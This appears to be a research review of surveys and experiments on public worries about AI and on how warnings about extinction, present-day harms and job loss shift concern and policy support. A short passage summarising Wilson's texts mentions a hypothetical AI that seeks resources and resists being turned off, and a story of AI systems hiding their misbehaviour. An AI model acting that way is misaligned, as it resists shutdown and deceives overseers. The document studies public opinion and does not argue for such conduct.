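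*What's scaring people about AI?*, Travis M.'s version for general readers, calls the top three worries "substantially more worrying" than the rest. The technical report more accurately calls the same gap small. Authoritarian control scored a quarter of a point higher than jobs on a four-point range, and the margins of error for some of the top three worries overlapped with the margin for jobs.

People who worried about one danger tended to worry about the others too. The average correlation between two worries was 0.48, and a single factor accounted for about half of the variation in all 16. The second figure is roughly what the first implies, because if 16 questions all correlate at 0.48, the largest factor should explain about (1 + 15 × 0.48) / 16 ≈ 51% of the variation. Travis M. infers that people have a general level of concern about AI. The correlations could also arise because some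 people give high ratings on any scale, a habit that MaxDiff is designed to remove. If the general level is real, choosing the best theme may matter less than campaigners think, because an audience worried about scams will usually be worried about jobs and weapons as well.

Respondents were more concerned for society than for themselves. About 55% expressed high concern about AI's effects on society, compared with 35% for effects on their own lives. Individually, 43% were more worried for society, 2.4% were more worried for themselves, and the rest were equally worried about both. This counts against the argument that a danger must feel personal before people will care about it. It could also explain why people worry about AI without doing anything, since it is easy to leave a problem to others when it mostly affects them.

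Political leaning made little difference to how concerned people were. Travis M. tested whether 12 characteristics, including age, education, income, religion and three measures of conservatism, predicted a person's average concern. Together they explained only 8% of the variation. Women and people who described themselves as spiritual were slightly more concerned. Conservatives were somewhat less worried about inequality (a correlation of −0.22) and discrimination (−0.16), but not detectably different on the other 14 worries. How much people said they knew about AI had no clear relationship with their concern.

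The study could have missed small differences. With 403 people, it had an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of about 0.14, and would often miss anything weaker. Putting three overlapping measures of conservatism into one analysis also makes each look less important than it would alone. The results rule out a large political divide in October 2025, but not a modest one.

### How large an effect the longer descriptions could have had

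The study also included an experiment in which 200 randomly chosen participants saw a one-sentence definition of each worry, and the other 203 saw the definition followed by a longer description with examples. The longer text on scams, for instance, described criminals who clone a child's voice and call the parents to ask for money. Average concern was 0.14 points higher among people who read the longer descriptions, but the difference was not statistically significant. Travis M. concluded that the extra information "made no difference."

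A rough calculation shows why that conclusion is too strong. It needs the standard deviation, a measure of how widely people's average scores were spread. The median was 2.63, and three-quarters of participants scored above 2. In a bell-shaped distribution the lower quarter begins about 0.67 standard deviations below the middle, which makes the standard deviation about 0.63 / 0.67, or 0.93. The standard error of the difference between the groups is then

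√(0.93² / 200 + 0.93² / 203) ≈ 0.093,

and the 95% interval runs from about −0.04 to 0.32. The longer descriptions might have done nothing, or they might have raised concern by almost a third of a point.

To have an 80% chance of a significant result, a study this size needs a true effect of about 2.8 standard errors, or 0.26 points. If the true effect were the observed 0.14 points, the study would have had only about a one in three chance of detecting it. With about 700 people per group, that chance would have been 80%.

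An effect of 0.14 would also be worth having. On a scale from 0 to 4, it is 3.5% of the range, near the top of the 1 to 4 points that most messages produced in the 2026 climate megastudy. It is also more than twice the gap between jobs and concentration of power in the study's ranking. Both groups had read a warning about every danger, so the experiment measured only what the extra detail added, not the effect of hearing about the dangers in the first place.

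### Why the rankings disagree

Larger surveys ranked the worries in yet another order. Anthropic (2026) surveyed nearly 52,000 Americans in November and December 2025. Respondents chose the harms that worried them from a list of 20 and then rated how worried they were. Job loss came first, followed by cognitive dependency, the fear that people will lose the ability to think for themselves. In Verasight's *What worries people about AI*, a September 2025 survey of 1,519 people, misinformation was slightly ahead of job loss.

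| Source | What people did | Highest results | Where jobs came |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trippenbach and colleagues, message test | Picked the most and least compelling of four messages | Jobs, children | First of 6 themes |
| Seismic Foundation, five countries | Said whether they were concerned | Relationships 60%, mass unemployment 57% | Just behind relationships |
| Travis M. | Rated each worry from 0 to 4 | Misinformation, scams, authoritarian control | Fourth of 16 worries |
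| Anthropic | Marked worries on a list, then rated them | Job loss 64%, cognitive dependency 56%, misinformation 52% | First of 20 harms |
| Verasight | Rated each worry | Misinformation 86%, job loss 82%, bias 81% | Just behind misinformation |

Much of the disagreement comes from the lists, because people can only choose worries that are on them. Cognitive dependency came second in Anthropic's survey but was not among Clearer Thinking's 16 worries. Clearer Thinking also left out data centers and children's access to inappropriate content, both of which became more prominent during the study. Even a shared label can cover different worries. Verasight asked about misinformation in the output of AI systems, which might mean a chatbot getting facts wrong, while Clearer Thinking described deepfakes and swarms of fake accounts.

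The results also depend on how people answer. Someone who rates each worry separately can be alarmed by all of them, so the top worries on Verasight's list are within five points of each other. Marking worries on a list takes more effort, which may be one reason Anthropic's percentages are lower.

Jobs rank at or near the top in every survey, regardless of who paid for it or how people answered. This supports Seismic's advice on jobs better than its own message test does. Relationships rank much less consistently. They narrowly beat jobs in Seismic's survey, trailed at 67% in Verasight's and came second to last in Clearer Thinking's. Seismic asked about AI replacing human relationships, while Clearer Thinking asked about bonds with AI companions, which people may fear less. Only the message test treated children as a separate theme, so these surveys neither confirm nor contradict its finding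 about them. Superintelligence ranked low in the Clearer Thinking study, which is consistent with how poorly extinction messages performed.

The surveys also disagree about which groups worry more about jobs. The Decoder's *Over half of Americans fear losing both their jobs* reports that in Anthropic's data the worry grew with education. Trippenbach and colleagues found it stronger among people on lower incomes, who tend to have less education. The surveys covered different countries and asked different questions, which might explain the disagreement, but a campaign should check before assuming that a jobs message is mainly for one class of worker.

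A warning about a highly ranked worry may not change many minds. Someone who already rates their concern about misinformation at 4 out of 4 cannot give a higher rating after reading a message about it. A warning about a less familiar danger might raise concern more, even if few people would name that danger as their main worry.

Worry about jobs has kept growing. Pew Research Center (2026) found in June that 71% of Americans expected AI to lead to fewer jobs over the next 20 years, up from 64% in August 2024. Over the same period, the share who felt more concerned than excited about AI rose only from 51% to 52%. If Seismic repeated its message test today, the jobs message might win by a larger margin, or it might have become so familiar that people would prefer a different one.

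## Experiments comparing extinction warnings with present-day harms

Extinction messages came last in the ranking test by Trippenbach and colleagues, which had no control group. Few researchers have run controlled experiments on warnings of AI catastrophe. The largest set of such experiments, with 10,800 participants, tested whether these warnings make people less concerned about the harms AI already causes.

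### The distraction hypothesis

The complaint that talk of extinction distracts from present-day harms became prominent in 2023, but Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, cite a 2016 article in Nature and connect the complaint to a long-standing worry that misguided fears about AI will misdirect resources. One expert interviewed for *Expert views about missing AI narratives* suggested this could happen because the "wonderful stories" in Max Tegmark's and Nick Bostrom's books make the dangers of very advanced AI easy to talk about, whether or not they are the greatest risk.

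The complaint that extinction warnings distract from present-day harms can be about individuals or institutions. A person might read about extinction and then worry less about biased hiring software. A government might spend its limited time on extinction and never regulate that software, even if voters still worry about it as much as before. Critics had some reason to watch governments. *Big bang, low bar* recounts that existential risk from AI had come up at the White House, in Downing Street and in the European Parliament before Britain held its AI Safety Summit in November 2023. A survey experiment can test only the claim about individuals.

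Hoes and Gilardi call that claim the distraction hypothesis. Suppose the control group rated the likelihood of biased AI decisions 7 out of 10 on average. An average of 6.5 in the extinction group would support the hypothesis, if the groups were large enough to rule out chance. Equal ratings would count against it. Higher ratings would suggest that worry about one risk increases worry about the other, which *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* argues is the usual pattern.

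### What participants read and answered

Hoes and Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, ran three preregistered experiments in 2024. The first, in February, had 3,000 American participants. The second, in May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third, in June, had 4,800 Americans. They recruited all participants through Prolific, an online survey platform, and balanced the samples for ideology and gender. Nobody could take part twice.

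One group of participants saw five headlines about AI as a threat to human survival, each with its opening text. Another group saw five about present-day harms, and a third saw five about AI's benefits. The control group saw no headlines. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real news items in the style of the New York Times so that the items would differ in topic but not in style. The exact wording is in the paper's appendix.

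Everyone then rated existential risks, immediate risks and benefits. In the first study, they rated how likely AI was to cause "or be capable of causing" each outcome. Hoes and Gilardi later realized that this question might mix up how probable an outcome is with how bad it would be. In the second study, they asked separately about likelihood (the chance that the outcome would occur within ten years) and impact (how significant it would be if it did). The third study used all three questions.

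### What the extinction headlines changed

The table shows the difference between people who saw the extinction headlines and the control group. The P-value is the probability of getting a difference at least this large if the headlines had no effect. Hoes and Gilardi preregistered 69 hypotheses. With that many tests, a few will look significant by chance, so they also calculated adjusted P-values that allow for this.

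| Belief | Study | Scale | Effect | Adjusted P-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI can cause existential risks | 1 | 1–5 | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI can cause immediate risks | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Immediate risks are likely within ten years | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
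| Immediate risks would have a large impact | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The headlines made people more likely to think that AI could cause a catastrophe. The increase was 0.28 points on a five-point scale, or 7% of the range, a larger effect than most of the climate messages had in the 2026 megastudy. The comparison slightly favors the headlines, because people were asked about exactly what they had just read.

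Six of the seven estimates for present-day harms are positive, whereas the distraction hypothesis predicts negative ones. In the first study, people who read about extinction became significantly more likely to think that AI could also cause immediate harm. The later estimates were smaller and not significant after adjustment.

The exception is the second study's 0.42-point fall in how serious people thought present-day harms would be, which narrowly missed significance after adjustment. Hoes and Gilardi ran the third study partly to check whether their earlier findings would hold up, and this one did not. The new estimate was +0.11 (unadjusted P = 0.45), which implies a standard error of about 0.15 and a 95% interval from about −0.18 to 0.40. A fall of 0.42 is well outside that interval.

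The fall in the second study could be due to chance or to differences between the studies. Half of the second study's participants were British, and all of its participants rated one statement about immediate risks, while those in the third study rated several. A simple average of the two estimates is a fall of 0.16 points, less than 2% of the scale. Extinction headlines might therefore make present-day harms seem very slightly less serious, but a large effect is unlikely. The phrase "do not distract" in the paper's title is a little too strong. The results section is more accurate in reporting no "consistent evidence" of distraction.

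Researcher bias is unlikely to explain the result. When announcing the paper, Hoes called extinction warnings "sci-fi doom", a phrase that someone hoping to defend them would not use.

### What people believed about each kind of risk

Participants in the third study thought AI was less capable of causing existential risks than immediate ones, and less likely to do so, whatever they had read. Hoes and Gilardi conclude that people are "much more concerned" about immediate risks, and their university repeated this in a press release titled *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*. But the three questions measured what people believed AI would do, not how concerned they were. Someone can think extinction is unlikely and still worry about it more than about biased software.

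Participants thought existential risks would be about as significant as immediate risks or benefits if they occurred, which, taken literally, puts human extinction on a level with misinformation. Most answers may have been near the top of the scale, or people may have marked down an outcome they didn't believe in, even though they were told to assume it had happened. In either case, the impact question is a weak measure of how bad people think extinction would be. It also produced the only sign of distraction.

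Hoes and Gilardi also used factor analysis, which identifies questions whose answers tend to go together, and found that questions about existential and immediate risks formed separate groups. In the Clearer Thinking survey, by contrast, a single factor accounted for half of the variation in 16 worries. Both findings could be right, because people who worry more than average about everything can still think of extinction and job loss as different kinds of problem.

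### What the design cannot show

Each person took part once, so the experiments can't show whether the effects lasted a week, or whether months of extinction coverage would reduce concern about present-day harms even though five headlines did not. They also took place in the first half of 2024, when the public had heard much less about AI than it has now.

The article contains little evidence about salience or behavior. In the earlier studies, Hoes and Gilardi also asked people to rank the risks by impact, to say how important other social issues were, and to support or sign a petition for responsible AI development. But in the article they discuss only results on capability, likelihood and impact. Those results don't show whether extinction headlines would collect more signatures than headlines about bias.

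Competition for attention is even harder to study this way, because the experiments compare people who read about extinction with a control group that read nothing. An editor with one free slot on the front page has to choose between a story about extinction and one about bias. If extinction gets the slot, readers don't become less worried about bias, but they miss a story that might have made them more worried. Comparing the extinction group with the group that read about present-day harms would come closer to measuring that loss.

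News coverage gives a rough idea of how much extinction warnings compete with present-day harms for attention. *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (2025) used a language model to categorize the AI risks in a collection of news articles. Existential risks made up about 3.5% of the total and risks from AI laws and policies about 6.1%, so extinction hardly seems to be crowding out other risks. However, an average can hide short bursts of coverage, such as the one that followed the extinction statement of May 2023, and the amount of news coverage is a poor guide to how ministers spend their time.

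*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on treating AI systems as if they were human, reaches a similar conclusion. It accepts the experiments as evidence that extinction warnings do not simply distract individuals from present-day harms, but leaves open how the warnings affect funding, expertise and regulators' attention. It also cites an argument by Domínguez Hernández and colleagues that influential plans for governing AI can obscure well-documented social and environmental harms.

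If warnings about jobs and children made people less worried about catastrophe, the strategy that Trippenbach and colleagues recommend would have a serious drawback for campaigners whose main fear is extinction. Hoes and Gilardi had a group that could test this, but their article reports only the effects of the extinction headlines.

### Articles for and against AI

An American experiment published in Science Communication in 2025 went further and measured support for regulation. It compared good news about AI with bad news, so it doesn't show whether warnings about catastrophe work better than warnings about everyday harm. It does show how much a one-sided article can change opinion.

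In May 2024, the researchers surveyed a panel matched to the US census, with funding from Georgia State University. They analyzed answers from 3,036 people, who all read a one-sentence definition of AI. The 1,330 people in the control group read nothing else. Another 829 read a 426-word mock news article, "The Benefits of AI: Better Lives for Us All," which promised more accurate diagnoses, more efficient work, safer streets and personalized lessons. The remaining 877 read a negative article of similar length on the same topics, which warned, for example, that students might never learn to write and would spend more time with devices than with teachers.

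The negative article had larger effects than the positive one on all the outcomes, which participants rated from 1 to 7:

| Outcome | Positive article | Negative article |
|---|---|---|
| AI will be good for jobs, health care, safety, education and quality of life | +0.40 | −0.80 |
| AI's benefits outweigh its risks | +0.24 | −0.67 |
| Support for developing AI further | +0.24 | −0.67 |
| Importance of federal regulation | no significant effect | +0.21 |
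| Scientists should understand all the problems before releasing more AI | no significant effect | +0.31 |

The figures for the second and third outcomes are identical in the article's text, which may be a slip.

A fall of 0.80 is 13% of the scale, several times the effect of a typical political message. But participants had just read that AI would be bad for jobs, health care, safety and education, and the researchers then asked them about those same subjects. Some may have repeated what they had read. The question about regulation was less closely related to the article, and the effect on it was 0.21 points, or 3.5% of the scale. That is probably a better guide to what a campaign could expect, and it is in line with the climate research.

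The negative article also increased agreement, by 0.22 points, that science replaces old problems with new ones instead of solving them. That is a drawback for a campaign that wants voters to listen to worried scientists.

All these estimates are less certain because the researchers removed anyone who spent less than 30 seconds on an article, and the control group had no article. The rule could therefore remove hurried or uninterested people from the other two groups but not from the control group. If such people have different opinions about AI, part of each difference comes from who was removed rather than from what people read. The control group was much larger than the others, perhaps because of this rule or perhaps by design.

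*Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI* (Bingaman et al., 2021) tested single sentences and found much smaller effects, so length seems to matter. One sentence presented AI as social progress. The other said it "brings many dangers, will disrupt lives, and could spell the end of humanity." Support for developing AI was 58% among people who read neither sentence, 59% among those who read the hopeful one and 55% among those who read the frightening one. Adding pictures of menacing movie robots made no difference. The frightening sentence mentioned both disruption and extinction, so this experiment can't separate their effects either.

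### Measuring the same people before and after

The Existential Risk Observatory, a nonprofit that wants the public to know about threats to human survival, was among the first to test extinction messages about AI. *Paper Summary* (2023) describes ten surveys that Alexia Georgiadis ran there, with 50 people each, in the United States and the Netherlands. Participants answered the same questions before and after reading an article or watching a video about AI and extinction. The material included a Vox explainer, a Salon article, two pieces from the Dutch newspaper Trouw, a CNN segment about Stephen Hawking's warning and a video of Elon Musk.

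On average, participants put the chance that AI would cause human extinction within a century at 13.5% beforehand and 20.3% afterward. Georgiadis also asked them to list the events most likely to wipe out humanity. An average of 40% of people added AI to their list or moved it up, with a range of 26% to 64% depending on the item. Videos raised the estimated chance of extinction by 4.8 points more than articles did. However, the two English-language videos featured Hawking and Musk, so the speakers' fame may explain the difference as well as the format.

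A reader objected that American Prolific users are unusually liberal and educated, and that 74% of them had voted for Joe Biden over Donald Trump. Georgiadis had not reweighted the answers to correct for this. The objection is fair if the results are treated as representative of the American public. Hoes and Gilardi also used Prolific, but they balanced their samples for ideology.

The lack of a control group is a bigger problem. When people answer a question, watch a video about AI killing everyone and then answer the same question again, they can easily guess what the researcher hopes to find. Some will raise their answer to be helpful, or because it seems odd not to react to a warning. Others might have given a different number the second time anyway, since few people have a settled estimate of the chance of extinction. A control group that answered twice after watching something unrelated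 would have shown how much of the 6.8-point rise came from these causes. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a survey with the same before-and-after design, taken among the audience at a Harvard book talk in March 2026.

The 40% figure is also less impressive than it looks. The Observatory's team told a reader that more than 90% of people did not mention AI or robots when asked to name three possible causes of extinction. Most participants therefore had room to add AI, but the majority did not move it up even after just seeing an item about it.

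Since then, the Observatory has kept asking Americans the same open-ended question, without showing them anything first. Existential Risk Observatory's *24% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk* surveyed 300 people, and almost a quarter named AI. The margin of error is about 5 points either way, but the increase is too large to be chance. It suggests that the idea has spread, but the survey doesn't identify which warnings or events spread it.

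### Asking readers whether they changed their minds

Wilson (2025) used a simpler method and got far more dramatic results. Noah Wilson, who wanted to help build a mass movement for AI safety, asked 100 Americans to read one of four short texts about catastrophic risk and then say how it had affected their concern and their support for federal regulation. Twenty of them were Wilson's friends and family, and the other 80 came from Prolific at a total cost of $125.71. Each text had 25 readers:

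- a summary of experts' warnings;
- an explanation of how an AI that takes its goals literally could come to seek resources and resist being turned off;
- an analogy in which an eight-year-old inherits a trillion-dollar company and must hire an adult to run it, without being able to tell honest applicants from schemers;
- a story in which companies and governments gradually hand over control to AI systems that have learned to hide their misbehavior.

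After reading for about three minutes, 79% of participants said they were more concerned and about 80% said they supported regulation more. Wilson concluded that changing people's minds about catastrophic risk is "highly tractable."

The question Wilson asked can't support that conclusion. To answer it accurately, people would have to remember how concerned they were three minutes earlier and compare that with how concerned they are now. Most people probably just say whether they agreed with the text. Someone who already favored regulation and liked the article will report being "more supportive," even though their view of regulation hasn't changed. Politeness also inflates the answers, especially among the author's relatives.

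The Science Communication experiment shows how large the gap between self-reported and measured persuasion could be. Its negative article raised readers' ratings of the importance of regulation by an average of 0.21 points on a seven-point scale, the same average as if 21% of readers had moved up one point and the rest had not changed. If readers had instead been asked whether the article made them more supportive, a large majority might well have said yes. The two studies used different texts, so this is only an illustration, but a campaign that relied on the self-reports could expect to win over four readers in five and fall far short of that.

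Wilson's comparison of the four texts is also inconclusive. The story about gradual loss of control scored highest and the explanation of literal goals lowest, but the differences were not statistically significant (P = 0.18 for concern and 0.40 for regulation). Wilson acknowledged this, but reported effect sizes (Cohen's f) of 0.228 and 0.176 as evidence that reading had a moderate effect on concern and a weaker one on support for regulation. Those effect sizes come from the same test and measure how much scores differed among the four texts, not whether reading any of them changed people's minds.

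### The missing experiment on policy support

It is very hard to find experiments that randomly assign people to warnings about catastrophic or everyday harms and then report their support for specific AI laws, and none seems to have appeared in 2026. Hoes and Gilardi asked participants about AI policies in their second study, but the main article does not report the answers.

In a March 2026 trial measuring British adults' willingness to act, Social Change Lab randomly assigned participants to read about different harms from AI. According to *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, environmental harm scored highest, at 100, and human extinction lowest, at 14. By the end, more than a quarter of all participants had signed a real petition for AI regulation.

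Since the top harm scored 100, the index probably measures each harm relative to the most successful one, so a score of 14 doesn't mean that 14% of people would act. The index also doesn't show whether reading about extinction worked better than reading nothing. The petition figure combines all participants, so it doesn't show which harm led people to sign. The lab planned eight conditions in its funding proposal, *How to mobilize people on AI risk*. If it kept to that number, each condition had about 430 of the 3,467 participants, and a difference in signing rates of less than about 6 percentage points between two conditions could easily be due to chance.

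The proposal also lists the Climate Emergency Fund among the lab's recent funders and says that its founder worked extensively with the climate movement Extinction Rebellion. This is a reason to check whether the environmental text was more vivid than the extinction text, though it doesn't make the result for environmental harm wrong.

A campaign that warns of catastrophe may need more than fear to win support for a law. A master's student at Oxford tested different emotional appeals about existential risk on 1,200 Americans, and reports in *Is fear productive when communicating AI x-risk* that fear was a major driver of support for pausing AI development. Convincing people that regulation would work seemed to matter even more than fear in winning support for it.

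## Experiments on messages about jobs

Jobs come at or near the top of most rankings of worries about AI, but experiments that made people more worried about jobs have usually failed to change which policies those people want. Some survey data suggest that warnings about lost work could win support for new laws. *Automation and Support for a Universal Basic Income* (Kirkpatrick and Hmielowski, 2025) found that Americans who were more anxious about automation were also more likely to support a universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone. But anxious people may favor such payments for other reasons, such as low pay.

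### Job losses in 2026, 2030 or 2060

The political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang tested whether a nearer threat to jobs is more persuasive. In March 2024, they randomly assigned 2,440 American adults to a control group or to one of three short texts. In each text, experts expected machine learning and robotics to replace workers in many professions, from software engineers and legal clerks to teachers and nurses. The texts differed only in the predicted arrival date of "transformative AI", which was 2026, 2030 or 2060.

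Participants then estimated when AI would take over their own job and other people's, rated how worried they were about losing work, and gave their views on policies including a universal basic income, limits on automation and government money for retraining. According to the abstract, reprinted in UC Merced's *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (2025), the three texts together increased concern about technological unemployment but had no effect on policy preferences. Earlier dates generally had no more effect than later ones on either measure.

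Menon and Zhang drew on construal-level theory, which holds that people think about distant events more abstractly than near ones. This implies that job losses forecast for 2026, two years away, should worry people more than losses forecast for 2060, 36 years away. Yet only the 2060 text significantly raised worry about losing a job, according to UC Merced's *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025). Menon and Zhang suggest that people may have found the distant forecast more believable, but they did not test how credible the forecasts seemed. Another possibility is that the 2026 text raised worry by almost as much but narrowly missed statistical significance.

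The experiment found no effect on support for policies, but that doesn't mean the effect was zero. If the four groups were equal in size, each had about 610 people. If half of the control group supported a policy, the 95% interval for the difference between the control group and everyone who read a forecast would extend about 4.6 points either side of the estimate. The experiment could therefore rule out an increase of 10 points, but it could easily miss the 1 to 4 points that most messages produced in the 2026 climate megastudy.

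Earlier experiments had mixed results. Haslberger, Gingrich and Bhatia (2024), in *Rage Against the Machine?*, describe a series of experiments in which Zhang gave people information about automation, either in general or in their own kind of job. The information changed their beliefs about the risks but not the policies they supported. In Spain, Gallego and colleagues found that such information increased support for slowing technological change, but not for compensating people who lose out from it.

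In the clearest exception, *The Impact of Fear of Automation*, Golin and Rauh told American workers how likely people in their occupation were to lose their jobs to automation. This changed how much taxation and government support the workers wanted, mostly among those who learned that their risk was higher than they had thought. A general forecast may have little effect because most people learn nothing new from it about their own prospects. But a specific warning is not enough by itself, since Zhang's job-specific information did not change policy views either.

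### "Your income" or "economies everywhere"

Trippenbach and colleagues advise campaigners to talk about harms people can relate to their own lives, partly because of the self-reference effect. An experiment by Alex Kirkpatrick, Jay Hmielowski and Amanda Boyd is a fairly direct test of that advice for jobs and money. They showed Americans a story about AI's economic effects. In one version AI would affect "your income," and in the other "economies everywhere."

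*How the Perceived Economic Risk of Workplace AI Affects Sharing*, from the University of Florida, reports that people who read about economies everywhere felt the issue was more relevant to them personally. Those who found it more relevant saw greater economic risks from AI, and those who saw greater risks were more willing to share the story. Kirkpatrick's 2022 doctoral dissertation, *Communicating Proximity*, which appears to describe the same experiment, notes that the first result was the opposite of what construal-level theory predicts.

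Only the effect on relevance comes from comparing randomly assigned groups. The links from relevance to risk and from risk to sharing are correlations, and people who follow technology closely might score high on all three measures. Willingness to share a story is also weak evidence of support for a law.

The result still counts against the idea that adding "you" makes a warning personal. Perhaps readers check a claim about "your income" against their own situation, and a nurse or an electrician may decide that it is wrong. It is harder to feel exempt from a change to the whole economy. Similarly, in the Clearer Thinking survey, far more people worried about AI's effects on society than about its effects on their own lives.

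Personal relevance can still be useful. In the Florida study, people who felt the issue was relevant to them were more worried, but telling readers that their own income was at stake failed to create that feeling. Golin and Rauh may have succeeded because they gave workers a figure for their occupation, which is harder to dismiss than a general claim about "your income." A campaign could write "AI could replace a third of the accounting jobs in this state" and let accountants and their families draw the conclusion for themselves.

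### A single total or a list of percentages

The way a message presents numbers can also change how threatening it seems. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Framing Effects of AI Unemployment Information*, ran seven experiments in China with 260 to 322 people each. In most of them, everyone read an invented forecast that AI would replace 58% of human jobs by 2033. Some people then read a list of the industries that would lose jobs, such as logistics, manufacturing and sales. Others read the same list with each industry's share of the 58%, such as 8% for logistics, 7% for manufacturing and 9% for sales.

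Wu and colleagues call the second version a "probability frame," but both groups saw a percentage for the total. The experiments therefore show the effect of splitting a large number into small ones, not that campaigners should avoid probabilities.

People who read the percentages found AI less threatening in all seven experiments. In the six with published averages, the difference was between 0.39 and 0.64 points on a seven-point scale (roughly 6% to 11% of the range). In one experiment, Wu and colleagues gave the percentage group a slightly worse forecast, 59% instead of 58%, but that group still rated large-scale unemployment from AI as less likely, at 57 out of 100 compared with 62.

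Wu and colleagues think people average the percentages instead of adding them. Seven percentages that average about 8% seem small, even though they add up to more than half of all jobs. The effect remained when the researchers used only two categories, services at 28% and everything else at 30%.

Confusing wording could also explain the result. In English translation, the text reads "About 8% of jobs replaced by AI will come from logistics," though the original Chinese may be clearer. Taken literally, the percentages are shares of the lost jobs, so they should add up to 100%. A puzzled reader might decide that AI will replace 8% of logistics jobs, a much milder forecast. With only two categories, the same misreading would turn a loss of 58% of all jobs into a loss of about 29%. Someone who read the text that way would have good reason to feel less threatened.

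In the sixth experiment, which measured policy views, people who saw the percentages were more supportive of AI research, including national funding for it, with an average of 5.25 compared with 4.68. This shift is larger than most messages produce, but it does not contradict Menon and Zhang. Everyone in the Chinese study read a forecast of mass unemployment, so the study can't show whether a warning about jobs changes opinions compared with no warning. Supporting AI research also differs from supporting help for people who lose their jobs.

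Wu and colleagues estimated that people feeling less threatened by AI accounted for 0.13 points of the 0.57-point gap in support, or less than a quarter. A campaign can't assume that making a jobs message more frightening will change policy views to the same degree.

The practical advice for campaigners is to give one total and leave out the breakdown. A company that wanted to make layoffs sound small could use the same finding and include the breakdown. In the first experiment, people who read a list of the industries without numbers felt no more threatened than people who read only that 58% of jobs would go.

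### Using ChatGPT before answering

Haslberger and colleagues tested experience with AI instead of a message about it. In July 2023, they recruited 1,041 working-age British adults who had ChatGPT accounts, though 23% said they never used them. Everyone did three tasks: improving an email about a workplace dispute, judging which of two opposing texts was more persuasive, and answering questions about a difficult text. The researchers encouraged 504 people to use ChatGPT and told the other 537 not to. They then asked everyone about their jobs, AI and government policy.

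The researchers expected people who used ChatGPT to become more afraid for their jobs, more negative about AI and more supportive of government help. The first two predictions were wrong. On average, using ChatGPT did not change people's fear of losing their jobs. It made them 5 to 8 percentage points more likely to see AI as beneficial, and 7 to 10 points less likely to call it a serious threat to humanity or want the government to limit some uses.

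Yet the people who had used ChatGPT supported government retraining programs more strongly and placed themselves further to the left politically. Their support for guaranteed jobs and for help for the unemployed also rose, but those effects were only marginally significant. Haslberger and colleagues think people expected to benefit from AI themselves but realized that others might not. They call this a sociotropic response, meaning one based on concern for society instead of self-interest.

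The explanation is plausible, but the researchers did not record it as a hypothesis before collecting the data. The averages also combine different results for men and women. Men's support for retraining rose by about 0.3 points on a five-point scale, while women's did not change. Men's support for helping the unemployed also rose by about 0.3 points, but women's fell by about the same amount. A general concern for other people would not obviously affect men and women in opposite ways.

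Even so, the study is a good reason to treat support for different AI policies as separate outcomes. Half an hour with ChatGPT made people more willing to help workers but less willing to restrict AI. A conversation that increases support for retraining could therefore reduce support for a campaign for compulsory safety tests.

### Why worry about jobs may not become a demand for policy

Many people think AI will mostly affect other people's jobs. In *Substance or Spectacle?*, Ford (2026) analyzed a December 2022 Pew survey in which 71% of workers expected AI to have a major impact on workers in general over the next 20 years, but only 40% expected a major impact on themselves. These answers can be consistent. If AI transformed 40% of jobs, almost anyone could reasonably call that a major impact on workers in general.

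*The Political Economy of Artificial Intelligence (2025)* reports that workers in Western Europe whose jobs are highly exposed to AI tend to expect better pay and prospects, and that greater exposure is associated with less support for redistribution. A warning aimed at these workers has to overcome their optimism before it can make them want protection.

But confidence about one's own job can't be the whole explanation. Menon and Zhang's texts raised concern about unemployment, yet policy views did not change. The British study showed that people can want more help for workers without feeling less secure themselves.

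Golin and Rauh found that information about the risk of automation changed workers' views on taxes and government support and made them more likely to say they would join a union, but did not affect their plans to retrain or switch occupations. This contrasts with the Seismic focus groups, where many participants thought it was up to them to retrain, which suggests that people treat job loss as a personal problem. Workers may say in a group discussion that they are responsible for their own careers but still want help when they learn how likely they are to lose their jobs.

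Another possibility is that most people already have beliefs about AI's economic effects that fit their politics, in which case one more forecast is unlikely to change their beliefs or their politics. *Causal Beliefs and the Potential for Political Backlash Against AI* groups people by how they think AI affects the economy. About 37.5% expected mainly negative effects, such as fewer jobs and lower wages, while 33.5% thought AI would complement workers' skills and bring benefits. Another 12% doubted it would have much effect, and 17% were highly uncertain. People who expected negative effects favored taxing and regulating AI, while those who expected benefits preferred helping workers adapt.

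Menon and Zhang favor this kind of explanation and call beliefs about automation "stubborn." It fits their results well, but people who already have an opinion may still change it. The negative article in the Science Communication experiment lowered people's expectations of AI much more than it raised their support for regulation, so expectations seem easier to change than policy preferences.

A warning about jobs may also make people lose faith in politics. The management researchers Armin Granulo, Andreas Raff and Christoph Fuchs had people in Britain and the United States read that AI would either replace human labor or create new jobs. Those who read about replacement had less trust in democratic institutions and were less willing to take part in political decisions about AI, according to AlphaGalileo's *Perceiving AI as a 'job killer' negatively influences attitudes towards democracy*.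 Because the experiments compared these two groups with each other, the hopeful scenario may have raised trust as much as the gloomy one lowered it. Still, someone who doubts that government works is unlikely to respond to a threat by asking for a new government program. Granulo and colleagues recommend telling people that democratic choices can shape how AI affects work, and a campaign could easily add this to a jobs message.

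Researchers may also be asking about policies that people don't want. Ramamurti reports in *How Americans Feel About a World Without Paid Work* that if people lose their jobs, Americans would rather have the government guarantee them work than pay everyone a basic income. The New Republic reported that working-class voters polled in 2026 wanted companies to give notice before replacing jobs with AI and to pay taxes toward programs for workers. An experiment that measures support for basic income could miss a rise in support for either demand. But Menon and Zhang also asked about retraining and limits on automation, and neither gained support.

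The simplest explanation is that any effect on policy support was too small to detect. If a warning made an extra 5% of people worry about their jobs, and half of them came to support retraining as a result, support would rise by only 2.5 points, which an experiment the size of Menon and Zhang's would usually miss. Their results are therefore compatible with worry having a real effect on policy views, but not with the much larger effect a campaigner might expect from how highly people rank jobs among their worries.

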